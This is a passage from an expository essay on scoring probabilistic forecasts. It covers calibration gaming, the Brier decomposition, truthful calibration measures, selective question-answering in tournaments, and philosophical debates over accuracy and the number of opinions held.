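If she has given probability p to k claims and a smaller share f of them is true, she reaches perfect calibration by adding k(p − f)/(1 − p) claims she knows are true and giving each one probability p. She needs 30 extra claims here, and would need 390 if she had given the ten claims 99%. An underconfident forecaster instead adds claims she knows are false. For example, someone who gave 60% to ten claims, nine of them true, needs five false ones. Both forecasters have to know how far off they were, so the trick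 suits a forecaster who learns the outcomes as she goes along.

### Answering 50% to everything

If a list contains each claim and its negation, exactly half the statements are true whatever the facts are, so a forecaster who answers 50% to everything is perfectly calibrated. Joyce credits this observation to Murphy. These answers get a Brier score of 0.25, which correctly shows that they are uninformative.

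An organiser can innocently produce such a list by asking about both X and not-X to neutralise an asymmetric scoring rule. Multiple-choice questions have the same weakness, because a forecaster who gives each of four options 25% is perfectly calibrated when exactly one is correct.

### The three parts of the Brier score

Murphy's decomposition shows what the extra questions change, provided the term for sorting truths from falsehoods is itself broken in two, as Murphy did. Group the claims by the probability that the forecaster gave them. Group j contains nⱼ of the N claims, with stated probability bⱼ, and a share fⱼ of them is true. Write f for the share of truths on the whole list. Then

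Brier = Σ (nⱼ/N)(bⱼ − fⱼ)² − Σ (nⱼ/N)(fⱼ − f)² + f(1 − f).

The first sum is the calibration term. The sum after the minus sign is the resolution, which measures how much the groups differ in their share of truths. More resolution is better, so the formula subtracts it. The last term is the uncertainty of the questions, which doesn't depend on the forecasts.

The formula can be derived from the average of (bⱼ − v)² over the claims in a single group, which is (bⱼ − fⱼ)² + fⱼ(1 − fⱼ). The first term is the calibration gap, and the second is the variance of the truth-values within the group. The average of that variance over all the groups is the sorting term, which equals f(1 − f) minus the resolution.

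| | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten original claims | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Thirty truths added at 100% | 0.0225 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.0825 |
| Thirty truths added at 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 50% on claims and their negations | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the forecaster adds the thirty truths and forecasts them honestly, her Brier score falls by 0.2475. Of this, 0.15 comes from the uncertainty term, because 90% of the list is now true instead of 60%. Another 0.0675 comes from the added questions diluting her calibration gap, and 0.03 comes from higher resolution.

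Subtracting the uncertainty, which leaves calibration minus resolution, doesn't fix this. The resulting score, where lower is again better, compares her with someone who gives every claim the list's overall frequency of truths. Adding the easy questions takes her from 0.09, clearly worse than that person, to −0.0075, slightly better. Her new resolution comes entirely from separating sums she has worked out from claims she judges badly. Subtracting the uncertainty corrects for a list that is easy throughout, but a forecaster can still improve her score by mixing easy questions with hard ones.

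Resolution alone would be no better as a measure. A forecaster who gives every falsehood a credence of 1 and every truth a credence of 0 separates the two perfectly, but has a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

### Calibration on selected subsequences

The forecaster who assigns 90% to all forty claims looks calibrated only because the test pools them. The gap is still 0.30 for the ten original claims and 0.10 for the thirty known truths. A stricter test would also require calibration on subsets of the list, but its designer would have to decide which subsets are fair to include.

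In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster, who derives every forecast from one probability distribution and updates it as outcomes arrive, expects to be well calibrated in the long run. The result also applies to subsets of her forecasts. Suppose she forecasts rain each day, and someone selects days by a rule that uses only what is known before each day's outcome, such as "every Tuesday", "every day after a wet one" or "every day with a forecast above 80%". Because the rule can't depend on that day's outcome, the difference between outcome and forecast on each selected day has an expected value of zero under her distribution. If the rule selects infinitely many days, a law of large numbers then makes her certain that the gap between her average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days will shrink to zero.

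The rule must select each day without using that day's outcome. Otherwise it could select exactly the days on which it rained, and only a forecaster who was certain of rain on those days would pass. The forecaster must also learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Suppose she has a credence of 0.7 in each of ten claims and knows that they are either all true or all false. Without feedback she will report 70% ten times, even though she knows in advance that the frequency of true claims will be 0% or 100%.

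Her confidence in her own calibration may also be misplaced. For any forecaster, Oakes (1985) shows how to construct a world in which she is badly calibrated. Whenever she gives rain a probability x of at most one half, its true chance is x + ½, and whenever she gives it more than one half, its true chance is 1 − x. Her 20% forecasts then come true about 70% of the time and her 70% forecasts about 30% of the time. None of her stated probabilities is right. Dawid himself thought the theorem's implications were destructive for the theory of coherence. A coherent forecaster must be certain beforehand that nothing like Oakes's world will happen to her, which is hard to defend as a requirement of rationality.

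A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also be well calibrated in the long run. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) recounts a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra, who gave a forecasting method that achieves this even if an adversary who has seen the earlier forecasts picks each outcome. The method's expected total calibration error over T days grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the error per day shrinks towards zero. Good calibration over the whole sequence is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster knows anything.

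### Many checking rules at once

Haghtalab and colleagues also describe a stronger notion of calibration, from 2011, that uses a family of checking rules. Each rule picks out a subset of the days, and the forecaster must be calibrated on every subset picked. If the family contains every possible subset, no forecaster can pass, because some subset will always match the outcomes closely. With 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, for example, one subset contains only the tosses that landed heads. An honest forecaster gave heads a 50% chance on each of those tosses, but the frequency of heads among them is 100%.

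A tester can still try a great many ways of separating the easy questions from the hard ones without being unfair to an honest forecaster, as long as each subset is large and fixed in advance, without anyone looking at the answers. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. If a forecaster reports the true chances, the probability that her average forecast on a subset of 1,000 questions differs from the observed frequency by more than 0.1 is at most 2e⁻²⁰, or about four in a billion. Even if the tester checks a million such subsets, she passes all of them with a probability above 99.5%.

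### Multicalibration

In 2018, researchers in algorithmic fairness introduced a related requirement called multicalibration, which is calibration on many overlapping groups at once. For every group G in some family and every stated probability b, the frequency of the outcome among the members of G who were given b must be within a small tolerance of b. Definitions usually relax this for very small groups, since a group of one can only have a frequency of 0 or 1.

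What this guarantees depends on the family. Suppose a model gives each of 400 patients a 50% chance of having a disease, and the true frequencies among groups of 100 are as follows:

| | Under 60 | 60 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Men | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the family consists of women, men, younger patients and older patients, the model is perfectly multicalibrated, but it is still off by 20 percentage points for every patient group in the middle of the table. Adding "women under 60" to the family would expose this error. If the family instead contains every group that the available information can distinguish, a multicalibrated model must predict each group's actual frequency, but there may be too few cases in each group to check.

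Multicalibration blocks the tactic of adding thirty easy claims if the family of groups separates them from the original ten. If those ten are about politics and the thirty are sums, the gap among the political claims stays at 0.30 however many sums the forecaster adds. She can get round the test by adding easy political claims instead. The 50% answers also fail if one of the groups is "claims worded without a negation" and most of these are true. The tester has to think of each relevant distinction before the forecaster exploits it.

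### Calibration measures that reward honest reports

Since 2024, computer scientists have tried to design calibration measures that don't reward lying. Haghtalab and colleagues call a calibration measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true chances gets the lowest expected error by reporting them. They also want it to be complete, meaning that the average error of honest forecasts of repeated coin tosses tends to zero, and sound, meaning that the average error of a constant wrong forecast does not. The Brier score is truthful and sound but not complete, because an honest forecaster of fair coin tosses has an error of 0.25 on every toss.

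They show that the usual calibration measures are not truthful, with an example that works like the thirty known truths. Events come in blocks of three: a fair coin toss, then an event that is certain not to occur, then one that is certain to occur. An honest forecaster reports 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 blocks, the coin will usually land heads slightly more or less than half the time, so her calibration error averages about 0.013. A dishonest forecaster changes one of the later forecasts after seeing each toss. After heads, she gives 50% to the event she knows will not occur, and after tails, to the one she knows will occur. Exactly half of her 50% forecasts then come true, so her calibration error is zero, but her Brier score is twice the honest forecaster's, 0.167 against 0.083.

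Their solution tosses a coin for each forecast to decide whether it counts, then computes a smoothed calibration error on the forecasts that do. The measure is the average of this error over all possible outcomes of the coin tosses. A forecaster can no longer be sure that both the original miss and its repair will count, so lying gains her much less. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that honest reports come within a constant factor of the lowest achievable expected error. This guarantee is weaker than propriety because a lie can still improve the score somewhat.

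A calibration measure can be exactly truthful when the forecaster reports everything before learning any outcome. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) start with a simpler way to cheat, which is to give the same answer to every question. If the true probabilities all differ, an honest forecaster never gives the same probability twice, so each of her forecasts forms its own group. The observed frequency in each group is 0 or 1, which makes her look badly calibrated. Someone who reports the average every time puts all the questions in one group, where the errors largely cancel.

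Their measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error, splits the forecasts at a threshold between 0 and 1 into a lower and an upper bin. In each bin it takes the sum of the forecasts minus the number of events that occurred, and squares the result. It then adds the two squares, divides by T², where T is the number of forecasts, and averages over all thresholds. Unlike standard squared calibration error, it doesn't divide by the size of each bin. If the outcomes are independent, the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances, so the part of the expected error that comes from chance is

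(1/T²) Σ pₜ(1 − pₜ),

where pₜ is the true chance of event t. This is the same however the forecasts fall into bins. What remains is a squared bias, which honest reports reduce to zero.

For two independent events with chances of 0.4 and 0.6, the expected scores are:

| Reports | Ordinary calibration error | Two-bin error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 (honest) | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
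| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

The uninformative answers halve the ordinary calibration error but tie with the honest ones under the two-bin measure. So on a fixed list of questions, a forecaster scored by the two-bin measure gains nothing by lying, but doesn't always gain by being informative. Hartline and colleagues prove that honesty is the unique best policy if the questions are a random sample and the forecaster must decide in advance how to answer each kind. For example, if the two questions above are drawn independently, with both kinds equally likely, always answering 0.5 adds 0.005 to the expected error, because both draws are sometimes of the same kind.

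Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, extend the approach to questions with more than two possible answers. A common test for such questions checks only whether the model's confidence in its top answer matches its accuracy, so the model can choose which proposition is scored. Suppose it gives one of ten labels a 50% chance and the other nine about 5.6% each. If it reports honestly, its expected squared error on that question is 0.25. If it names one of the unlikely labels instead, with confidence just above 10%, its expected error is only about 0.054, because that label is probably wrong. Lu and colleagues correct this by adding a penalty for wrong top answers, which becomes negligible as the number of questions grows. With the penalty, the expected error in this example is 0.75 for the honest report and about 1.00 for the dishonest one.

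They also tested versions of an image classifier trained on different subsets of the data. When they reduced the number of bins from 2,000 to 5, the relation between calibration and predictive quality reversed under the standard confidence error but stayed the same under their truthful error for separate classes. They attribute the reversal partly to the standard measure's bias toward coarse forecasts. With many bins, a model that gives varied answers has few cases in each bin, so chance adds more to its measured error.

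Hartline and colleagues left open whether exact truthfulness is also possible when outcomes arrive one at a time. In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove that no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful in this setting, even if the outcomes are independent. The idea is easiest to see for a measure that ignores the order of the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives the probability of heads for ten fair coin tosses, then forecasts ten events that are certain to occur. All ten tosses land tails with probability 1 in 1,024. If she is honest in that case, none of the events she gave 50% occur and all of those she gave 100% do, so she looks miscalibrated. If she keeps saying 50% instead, exactly half of the twenty events occur. When the sequence is long enough, any complete and sound measure must score the dishonest forecasts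 better, so she gains by lying in that rare case and staying honest otherwise.

For measures that do depend on order, Gokul and colleagues change a calibrated record into a miscalibrated one a single forecast at a time. The expected error must rise at some step, and they build a case in which a forecaster who reaches that step does better by lying. The gain their proof guarantees is tiny and shrinks exponentially with the number of forecasts. They also construct complete and sound measures that are very nearly truthful. One starts from a smoothed calibration error, excludes any error small enough to be due to chance, and adds a small multiple of the Brier score. Under this measure, the ratio of the honest forecaster's expected error to the lowest achievable expected error approaches 1 almost exponentially fast.

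A different problem arises if the measure assesses how well people can act on the forecasts. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, show that a forecaster may then do better by hedging against future uncertainty, instead of compensating for forecasts that have already failed.

These results compare different reports on the same questions, and they assume the forecaster knows the true chances or at least treats her credences as the true chances. They don't limit what she can gain by changing which questions are scored. Only six of the ten claims she put at 90% were true, so her two-bin error is 0.09. Adding thirty known truths at an honest 100% lowers it to about 0.0056. If she has already learned that only six of the ten were true, she can lower it to zero by adding the thirty at a false 90% instead. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because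 it covers only reports made before any outcome is known.

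## Forecasters who choose which questions to answer

In an open forecasting tournament, the organiser lets people skip questions, so a forecaster can improve her mean score by skipping the hard ones. Suppose a tournament has fifty coin tosses, each with a true chance of 50%, and fifty unlikely events, each with a true chance of 5%. A forecaster who knows these chances and reports them expects a Brier penalty of 0.25 on each coin toss and 0.0475 on each unlikely event. Her expected mean penalty is about 0.149 if she answers all hundred questions, but 0.0475 if she answers only the unlikely events.

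Her reports are honest in both cases, so her score improves by two thirds only because she skips the coin tosses. Assuming the events are independent, skipping the tosses hurts her score only if at least fourteen of the fifty unlikely events occur, which has a probability of about one in ten million. She doesn't need to forecast the remaining questions well to benefit. Someone who gave 36% to each unlikely event and skipped the rest would expect a score of 0.144, slightly better than a forecaster who knew every chance exactly and answered everything.

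A forecaster can lower her expected mean penalty by skipping any question whose expected penalty is above that mean. Other questions may then be above the new, lower mean, so she can gain by skipping those too. A forecaster with credences of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6 in three claims expects a mean penalty of 0.149 if she answers all three. This falls to 0.104 if she skips the last claim and to 0.0475 if she skips the last two. Requiring a minimum number of answers limits the tactic, but she can still choose the questions with the lowest expected penalties.

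Scoring forecasters by their totals doesn't solve the problem. If the organiser adds up penalties, forecasters do best by answering nothing. If the organiser adds up rewards, such as 1 minus the Brier penalty, they do best by answering everything, including questions they know nothing about, because a 50% guess still scores 0.75.

### Good forecasters answer more questions

Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, studied whether good and bad forecasters choose questions differently. They used a psychometric model, the kind that test designers use to estimate people's ability from their answers. They extended a recent model of probability forecasts to include data on which questions each person selected, then compared it with a simpler model to examine the assumption that a single underlying trait can account for the data.

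They found that good forecasters tend to select more questions than bad ones, and they conclude that selection data can improve estimates of ability beyond what the forecasts alone provide. Suppose, for illustration, that good forecasters answer 60% of questions and bad ones 40%, and that someone answers 12 out of 20. Before anyone looks at her forecasts, that record is already about five times (1.5⁴) as likely to come from a good forecaster as from a bad one.

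The finding is evidence against the suspicion that the best forecasters get their scores mainly by answering a few safe questions. It is not conclusive, because the number of questions answered doesn't measure how hard they were. Good forecasters might also answer more questions just because they have more time or interest.

Merkle and colleagues suggest that their model could give people a new incentive to take part, since answering more questions can raise a person's estimated ability. But bad forecasters can also answer more questions, and if everyone in the invented example answered 60% of the questions, the number answered would no longer distinguish the two groups. Data on which questions people choose therefore seem safer to use for research than for awarding prizes.

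The Good Judgment Project, a research group that ran large forecasting tournaments, chose its "superforecasters" by their rank at the end of each season. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), a season generally lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions, and forecasters were ranked by Brier score or, in prediction markets, by earnings. The project was part of a competition that gave every research group the same questions, as *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) describes. This makes the groups comparable, but it doesn't by itself stop individual members from skipping questions.

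### Four ways to treat a skipped question

Organisers can compare forecasters with one another, fill in the missing answers, or penalise forecasters for leaving them out. The table applies these fixes to the hundred questions above, assuming that the median forecaster gives 50% to the coin tosses and 10% to the unlikely events.

| Scoring method | Expected score, answering all | Expected score, answering only the unlikely events |
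|---|---|---|
| Mean penalty on answered questions | 0.149 | 0.0475 |
| Mean difference from the median forecaster, on answered questions | −0.00125 | −0.0025 |
| Mean over all questions, with the median forecast filled in | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Mean over all questions, with the worst penalty filled in | 0.149 | 0.524 |
| Mean over all questions, with 0.09 for each skipped question | 0.149 | 0.069 |

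Comparing forecasters removes the advantage of easy questions. Suppose that a forecaster has credence p and the median forecast is m. By her own lights, she expects a penalty of p(1 − p) if she reports honestly, and she expects the median forecast to get p(1 − p) + (m − p)². Her expected advantage is therefore

(m − p)².

The term p(1 − p), which is larger for harder questions, has cancelled. The forecaster can't expect to lose by answering, and she expects to gain most where she disagrees most with the others.

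Averaging over the answered questions brings the selection problem back, because she can raise her average by skipping questions on which she roughly agrees with the median. Suppose she differs from it by 0.3 on ten questions and by 0.1 on ninety. Her expected advantage is 0.018 per question if she answers everything and 0.09 if she answers only the ten. If the organiser adds up the advantages instead, her expected total is 1.8 if she answers everything and 0.9 if she answers only the ten. Filling in the median forecast for each skipped question has the same effect as adding up, because those questions then contribute an advantage of zero.

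The remaining weakness is that her score depends on who else answers. If she knows that an event has a 50% chance and the median forecast is 80%, she expects to gain 0.09. If the other forecasters also know the chance, she gains nothing. So she does best on questions that good forecasters have neglected. This may suit an organiser who wants to improve the group's forecasts, but it makes the score a poor measure of individual skill.

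### Forecasters who join late

Forecasters can also skip part of a question by joining late. Good Judgment Open uses software from Cultivate Labs to score forecasts. The software's Accuracy Score averages the difference between a forecaster's daily penalty and that day's median penalty over the days she had a forecast, then multiplies that average by the share of days she took part. This has the same effect as giving her the median penalty on the days she missed.

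In *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020) object that the score treats bad forecasters unfairly. In their example, four people forecast an event over two days, and the event then happens. Schuler and colleagues add the penalties for "yes" and "no", so daily Brier scores run from 0 to 2. Their proposed Quality Score assigns the worst penalty, 2, to each day without a forecast and gives later days more weight.

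| Forecaster | Probability given | Days with a forecast | Accuracy Score | Quality Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | Both | −0.50 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 75% | Second only | −0.25 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 25% | Both | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 25% | Second only | 0.25 | 1.49 |

Lower is better in both columns. The Accuracy Score ranks the fourth forecaster above the third, although both gave the same bad forecast and the fourth had an extra day to gather information. The Quality Score reverses this order. Which ranking is better depends on the purpose. The third forecaster faced a harder task on the first day, but anyone who relied on that forecaster would have been misled for longer.

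Assigning the worst penalty to skipped questions gives everyone a strong reason to answer, even with a guess. But the resulting score can depend more on how many questions someone answers than on how much they know. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, someone who gives 50% to every question gets an average penalty of 0.25. An expert who answers 60% of the questions with an average penalty of 0.10, and skips the rest, gets 0.46 overall.

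### Adjusting for difficulty

Another approach estimates how hard each question was and adjusts for it. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a range of methods, from standardised scores to item response models. A standardised score, or z-score, is the forecaster's penalty minus the average penalty on the question, divided by the standard deviation of the penalties. A score of −1 is one standard deviation better than average.

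Subtracting the average preserves the incentive to be honest if there are enough forecasters that one person's report barely affects the average. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't preserve it, because the spread of penalties depends on the outcome. Suppose the other forecasters give an event 5%, 10% and 15%. The standard deviation of their penalties is about 0.008 if the event doesn't happen and about 0.073 if it does. Dividing by these numbers therefore gives a penalty almost nine times as much weight when the event doesn't happen as when it does.

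Write w₁ for the weight if the event happens and w₀ for the weight if it doesn't. A forecaster with credence p minimises her expected score by reporting

pw₁ / (pw₁ + (1 − p)w₀).

With p = 0.10 and the weights above, her best report is about 1%. So an adjustment meant to make the scores fairer can give her a reason to lie if she can guess what the others will say. Fixing the weights in advance removes this incentive, as it does for any weights that would otherwise vary with the outcome.

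Item response models estimate forecasters' ability and questions' difficulty together. If people who do well elsewhere do badly on a question, the model rates it as hard, and a bad score on it lowers a forecaster's estimated ability less. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, built a version that incorporates proper scoring rules and applied it to geopolitical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. Its estimates of skill predicted people's Brier scores and activity in the fourth year better than their raw Brier scores did. Other versions allow for timing. Schuler and colleagues recommend such models for measuring skill and extend one to handle people who update a forecast several times.

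These models can still overrate specialists. Suppose someone knows a great deal about Kenyan politics and nothing about the other topics, and answers only the Kenyan questions. Other people find those questions hard, so a model that gives each person a single ability will rate her highly on every topic. The adjustment corrects for choosing questions that everyone finds easy, but not for choosing questions within one's own specialty.

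### A price for abstaining

An organiser can also let people skip questions for a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 0.09, a forecaster with credence p should answer only when p(1 − p) is at most 0.09, that is, when p is at most 10% or at least 90%. A penalty of 0.16 moves these limits to 20% and 80%, and at 0.25 nobody expects to gain by skipping. The penalty doesn't depend on the outcome, so people who answer still do best by reporting their actual credence.

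In the example of a hundred questions, the forecaster skips the coin tosses and takes a penalty of 0.09 for each. Her expected mean is 0.069, better than the 0.149 she would expect from answering everything, but the organiser has allowed for this by setting the penalty. Skipping the unlikely events as well would worsen her expected mean to 0.09.

A fixed penalty for abstaining also penalises overconfidence. Someone who gives 95% to claims with a true chance of 70% will answer them, and her average penalty will be about 0.27, three times the 0.09 for abstaining. But the organiser learns little about middling credences, because someone with a credence of 15% and someone with a credence of 50% both skip the question and receive the same penalty.

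If an evaluator collects all the answers and then drops, without penalty, those with a stated probability between 10% and 90%, the scoring rule is no longer proper. Suppose a forecaster has credences of 0.99 and 0.92 in two claims. If she reports both honestly, her expected mean penalty is about 0.042. If she reports 0.89 for the second claim, the evaluator drops it, and her expected mean penalty falls to about 0.010. A penalty of 0.09 for each dropped answer removes this incentive, because an honest answer to the second claim has an expected penalty of only 0.074.

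If the forecaster doesn't know about the filter, she has no reason to lie, but her middling credences still go unscored, however bad they are. Suppose a model gives 99% to five truths and 15% to five other truths. Its Brier score on all ten is 0.36, but an evaluator who drops the middling credences reports 0.0001. Scoring each dropped answer as 0.09 would give 0.045, which is still far too low. The evaluator has to score the middling credences to find out how good they are.

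### Phoebe and Daphne

Philosophers who assess beliefs by their accuracy face the same choice between averages and totals, because people don't have credences in every proposition. Richard Pettigrew gives the example of Phoebe, who has very accurate credences in a million propositions, and Daphne, whose credences in those and 999 million more are all only slightly more accurate than inaccurate. To put numbers on his example, suppose all the propositions are true, and Phoebe gives each of hers 0.99 while Daphne gives each of hers 0.51.

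| Measure | Phoebe | Daphne | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier penalty | 0.0001 | 0.2401 | Phoebe |
| Total Brier penalty | 100 | 240.1 million | Phoebe |
| Total of 1 minus the penalty | 999,900 | 759.9 million | Daphne |
| Total of 0.25 minus the penalty | 249,900 | 9.9 million | Daphne |

The last measure gives a credence of 0.5 no value, so it doesn't reward Daphne for mere guesses. Daphne wins anyway, because a tiny gain on each of a billion propositions adds up to more than Phoebe's large gain on each of a million. Daphne would overtake Phoebe with about 25 million opinions.

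The problem resembles what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If each life that is barely worth living adds a little value, then a large enough population of such lives is better than any given population of very happy people. In *Repugnant Accuracy*, Talbot illustrates the problem for beliefs by comparing two people. One is almost certain of all the wisdom that humanity will ever acquire. The other's only opinions are barely accurate guesses about whether there is a particle at each of a vast number of arbitrary places and times. A measure that adds up small gains must rank the second person higher, which Talbot thinks is obviously wrong.

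### Why averages reward having fewer opinions

Averaging would rank Phoebe first, but Carr, in *Epistemic Expansions*, shows that it also rewards people for giving up reasonable opinions. Suppose you have a credence of 0.8 in A, which is true, and then form a credence of 0.6 in B, which is also true. Your average Brier penalty rises from 0.04 to 0.10, even though your opinion about B is closer to the truth than to falsehood. Given these credences, you expect an average penalty of 0.20 with both opinions and 0.16 with only the first, so you would expect to lower your average by forgetting about B. The selective forecaster drops questions by the same calculation. Only opinions that are certain to be right, such as a credence of 1 in a tautology, give a perfect average whatever happens.

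Adding up penalties has a similar result, because having no opinion then counts as being perfectly accurate. If the total instead adds up rewards that are never negative, having no opinion counts the same as being certain of a falsehood, so any new credence that isn't completely wrong improves the total. Carr points out that even becoming certain of both a proposition and its negation could improve it. She adds that this need not be a reason to be incoherent, since some coherent credences in the same propositions would do better still. She doesn't rule out this way of scoring, but doubts that a very inaccurate opinion is always better than none.

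Carr and Talbot both argue against refusing to compare people who have opinions about different propositions. Carr argues that it is at least sometimes irrational to abandon an opinion without any change in the evidence, and that we can't criticise this using a measure that can't compare the situation before and after. Talbot argues that someone who knows every truth is surely better off than someone with a single true belief and no other opinions, but we couldn't say so if we refused to compare them. Averaging doesn't let us say so either, because both have a perfect average.

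Carr suggests treating a missing opinion like the most noncommittal one available, which in effect fills in the skipped questions. For a yes/no question, that is a credence of 0.5, with a penalty of 0.25. Someone with credence p then expects to gain 0.25 − p(1 − p) = (p − ½)² by having an opinion. This is the formula for comparing a forecaster with the median, with ½ in place of m. Nobody expects to gain by dropping an opinion, but an opinion that turns out to be worse than chance lowers the score.

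Carr acknowledges that there may be no unique noncommittal credence. The noncommittal credence that a car is red seems to be ½ if the possibilities are red and not red, but ⅓ if they are red, blue and green. Suppose the car is red and someone had a credence of 0.4 that it was, for a penalty of 0.36. This is better than the 0.44 for a credence of ⅓ but worse than the 0.25 for a credence of ½, so whether the person did better than chance depends on how we divide up the possibilities. The suggestion also doesn't help Phoebe. If each proposition she ignores adds 0.25 to her penalty, her total is about 249.8 million, still worse than Daphne's 240.1 million.

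### Ways to avoid the repugnant conclusion

We could give positive value only to very accurate credences, say those above 0.9 in a truth. Daphne's credences would then count against her. Talbot objects that a credence of 0.89 in a truth would also count against a person, so having enough of them would be worse than being certain of one falsehood. For example, if the value of a credence is 0.01 minus its Brier penalty, 472 credences of 0.89 in truths have a lower total value than one credence of 1 in a falsehood.

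Another option is to let each credence count for less as the number of credences grows. One such measure scores each credence as 0.25 minus its penalty, adds up these scores, and divides the total by the square root of the number of credences. Someone who is certain of a hundred truths gets 2.5, where higher is better. If she adds a hundred credences of 0.51 in other truths, her score falls to 1.84. If she instead becomes certain of one falsehood, it falls only to 2.41. Talbot argues that any measure of this type will sometimes give a higher score for adding a few bad opinions than for adding many mildly good ones.

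Talbot solves this by giving up extensionality and distinguishing interesting topics from boring ones. Accurate credences about boring topics have no value, or so little that no number of them could equal the value of one accurate credence about an interesting topic. This rules out the billion guesses about particles, but it doesn't help if Daphne's propositions are all interesting. Talbot replies that there may not be enough interesting propositions for the problem to arise, or that the conclusion is less repugnant when all the propositions are interesting.

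This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the theorem of Predd and colleagues to show that rational credences must be coherent. If boring credences have no value, someone with a credence of 0.9 in both a boring proposition and its negation loses nothing by it, just as a forecaster loses nothing by being incoherent about propositions that an organiser leaves unscored. Talbot concludes that an approach based on accuracy can't show that everyone should have entirely coherent credences.

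Pettigrew accepts the repugnant conclusion because he thinks every way of avoiding it has equally implausible consequences. Talbot replies that Pettigrew didn't consider the distinction between interesting and boring topics. An ethicist can't say that some people's lives contribute nothing, but it is common sense that some facts aren't worth knowing. I find that reply persuasive about value, but it doesn't settle who decides what is interesting.

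### Can a measure be neutral about the number of opinions?

Pettigrew also argues that accepting the conclusion needn't affect what it is rational to believe. He judges whether someone's credences are rational by comparing them only with other credences in the same propositions. Under a strictly proper rule, people then expect their own credences to score best, and nobody can do better by dropping opinions because the comparison excludes that option.

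Pérez Carballo's *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory* examines what happens without this restriction. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to rain, 30% to snow and 20% to a dry day, and may choose how finely to divide the possibilities. The table shows her expected score under three strictly proper rules. Higher scores are better under the spherical rule. For each outcome on her list, this rule takes the credence she gave to the correct answer about whether it happens and divides it by √(x² + (1 − x)²), where x is her credence in that outcome.

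| Distinctions she draws | Total Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty | Total spherical reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain 50%, snow 30%, dry 20% | 0.62 | 1.03 | 2.29 |
| Rain or snow 80%, dry 20% | 0.32 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Under the Brier and logarithmic rules, the forecaster expects to do best by drawing no distinctions. Averaging the Brier penalties doesn't change this, since the averages are 0.21, 0.16 and 0, the last for drawing no distinctions. Under the spherical rule, she expects a worse score if she drops distinctions, and Pérez Carballo proves that this holds for any coherent credences. But her total spherical score can improve when she adds distinctions she knows nothing about.

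He also proves that no measure can avoid both faults completely. If a measure always penalises dropping a distinction, then anyone who draws the finer distinctions expects to do better with them than without them. Someone who doesn't yet draw them must also expect the finer credences to do better than her own if she fills in the missing probabilities in the most favourable way. For continuous measures, the conflict remains even if she fills them in in the least favourable way.

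An organiser can avoid this by fixing the list and requiring an answer to every question. Pettigrew's restriction does the same for beliefs, but Pérez Carballo, in *Downwards Propriety in Epistemic Utility Theory*, argues that it is arbitrary. People can't simply choose their credences, so calling other credences in the same propositions "available" to someone can only mean that she could have had them. She could also have had credences in fewer propositions, all of which she already understands, but the same isn't true of propositions she can't yet entertain. He concludes that anyone who defends coherence by appeal to the value of credences alone must first show, on the same basis, that dropping opinions is never an improvement, and he doubts that anyone can.

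## Forecasters judged only when an extreme event has happened

Journalists and the public often look back at forecasts only when something dramatic has happened. They are then selecting forecasts after the outcome is known, whereas a forecaster who skips hard questions does so beforehand. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the 2007–08 financial crisis, after which economists who had predicted it gained a reputation for superior foresight. It also describes the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people in Italy in 2009. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after a trial over their failure to warn the public, though Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

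Even the best methods usually give a large earthquake a low probability, so an honest seismologist will look wrong whenever one occurs. If people check forecasts only after large earthquakes, someone who always predicts disaster will look better. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma.

### A biased forecaster who beats a perfect one

They demonstrate this with a simulation of 10,000 cases. In each case, the computer draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3, then draws the observation from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 2/3. The observations therefore have mean 0 and variance 1, and two thirds of that variance is unpredictable.

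The perfect forecaster knows μ and predicts it. The unconditional forecaster knows only the long-run distribution and always predicts 0. The extremist knows μ but predicts μ + 2.5. The table shows their errors over all cases and over the cases where the observation exceeded 1.64, about 5% of the total.

| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, all cases | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean absolute error, above 1.64 | Mean squared error, above 1.64 |
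|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.35 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 0.99 | 2.04 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 6.96 | 1.16 | 1.61 |

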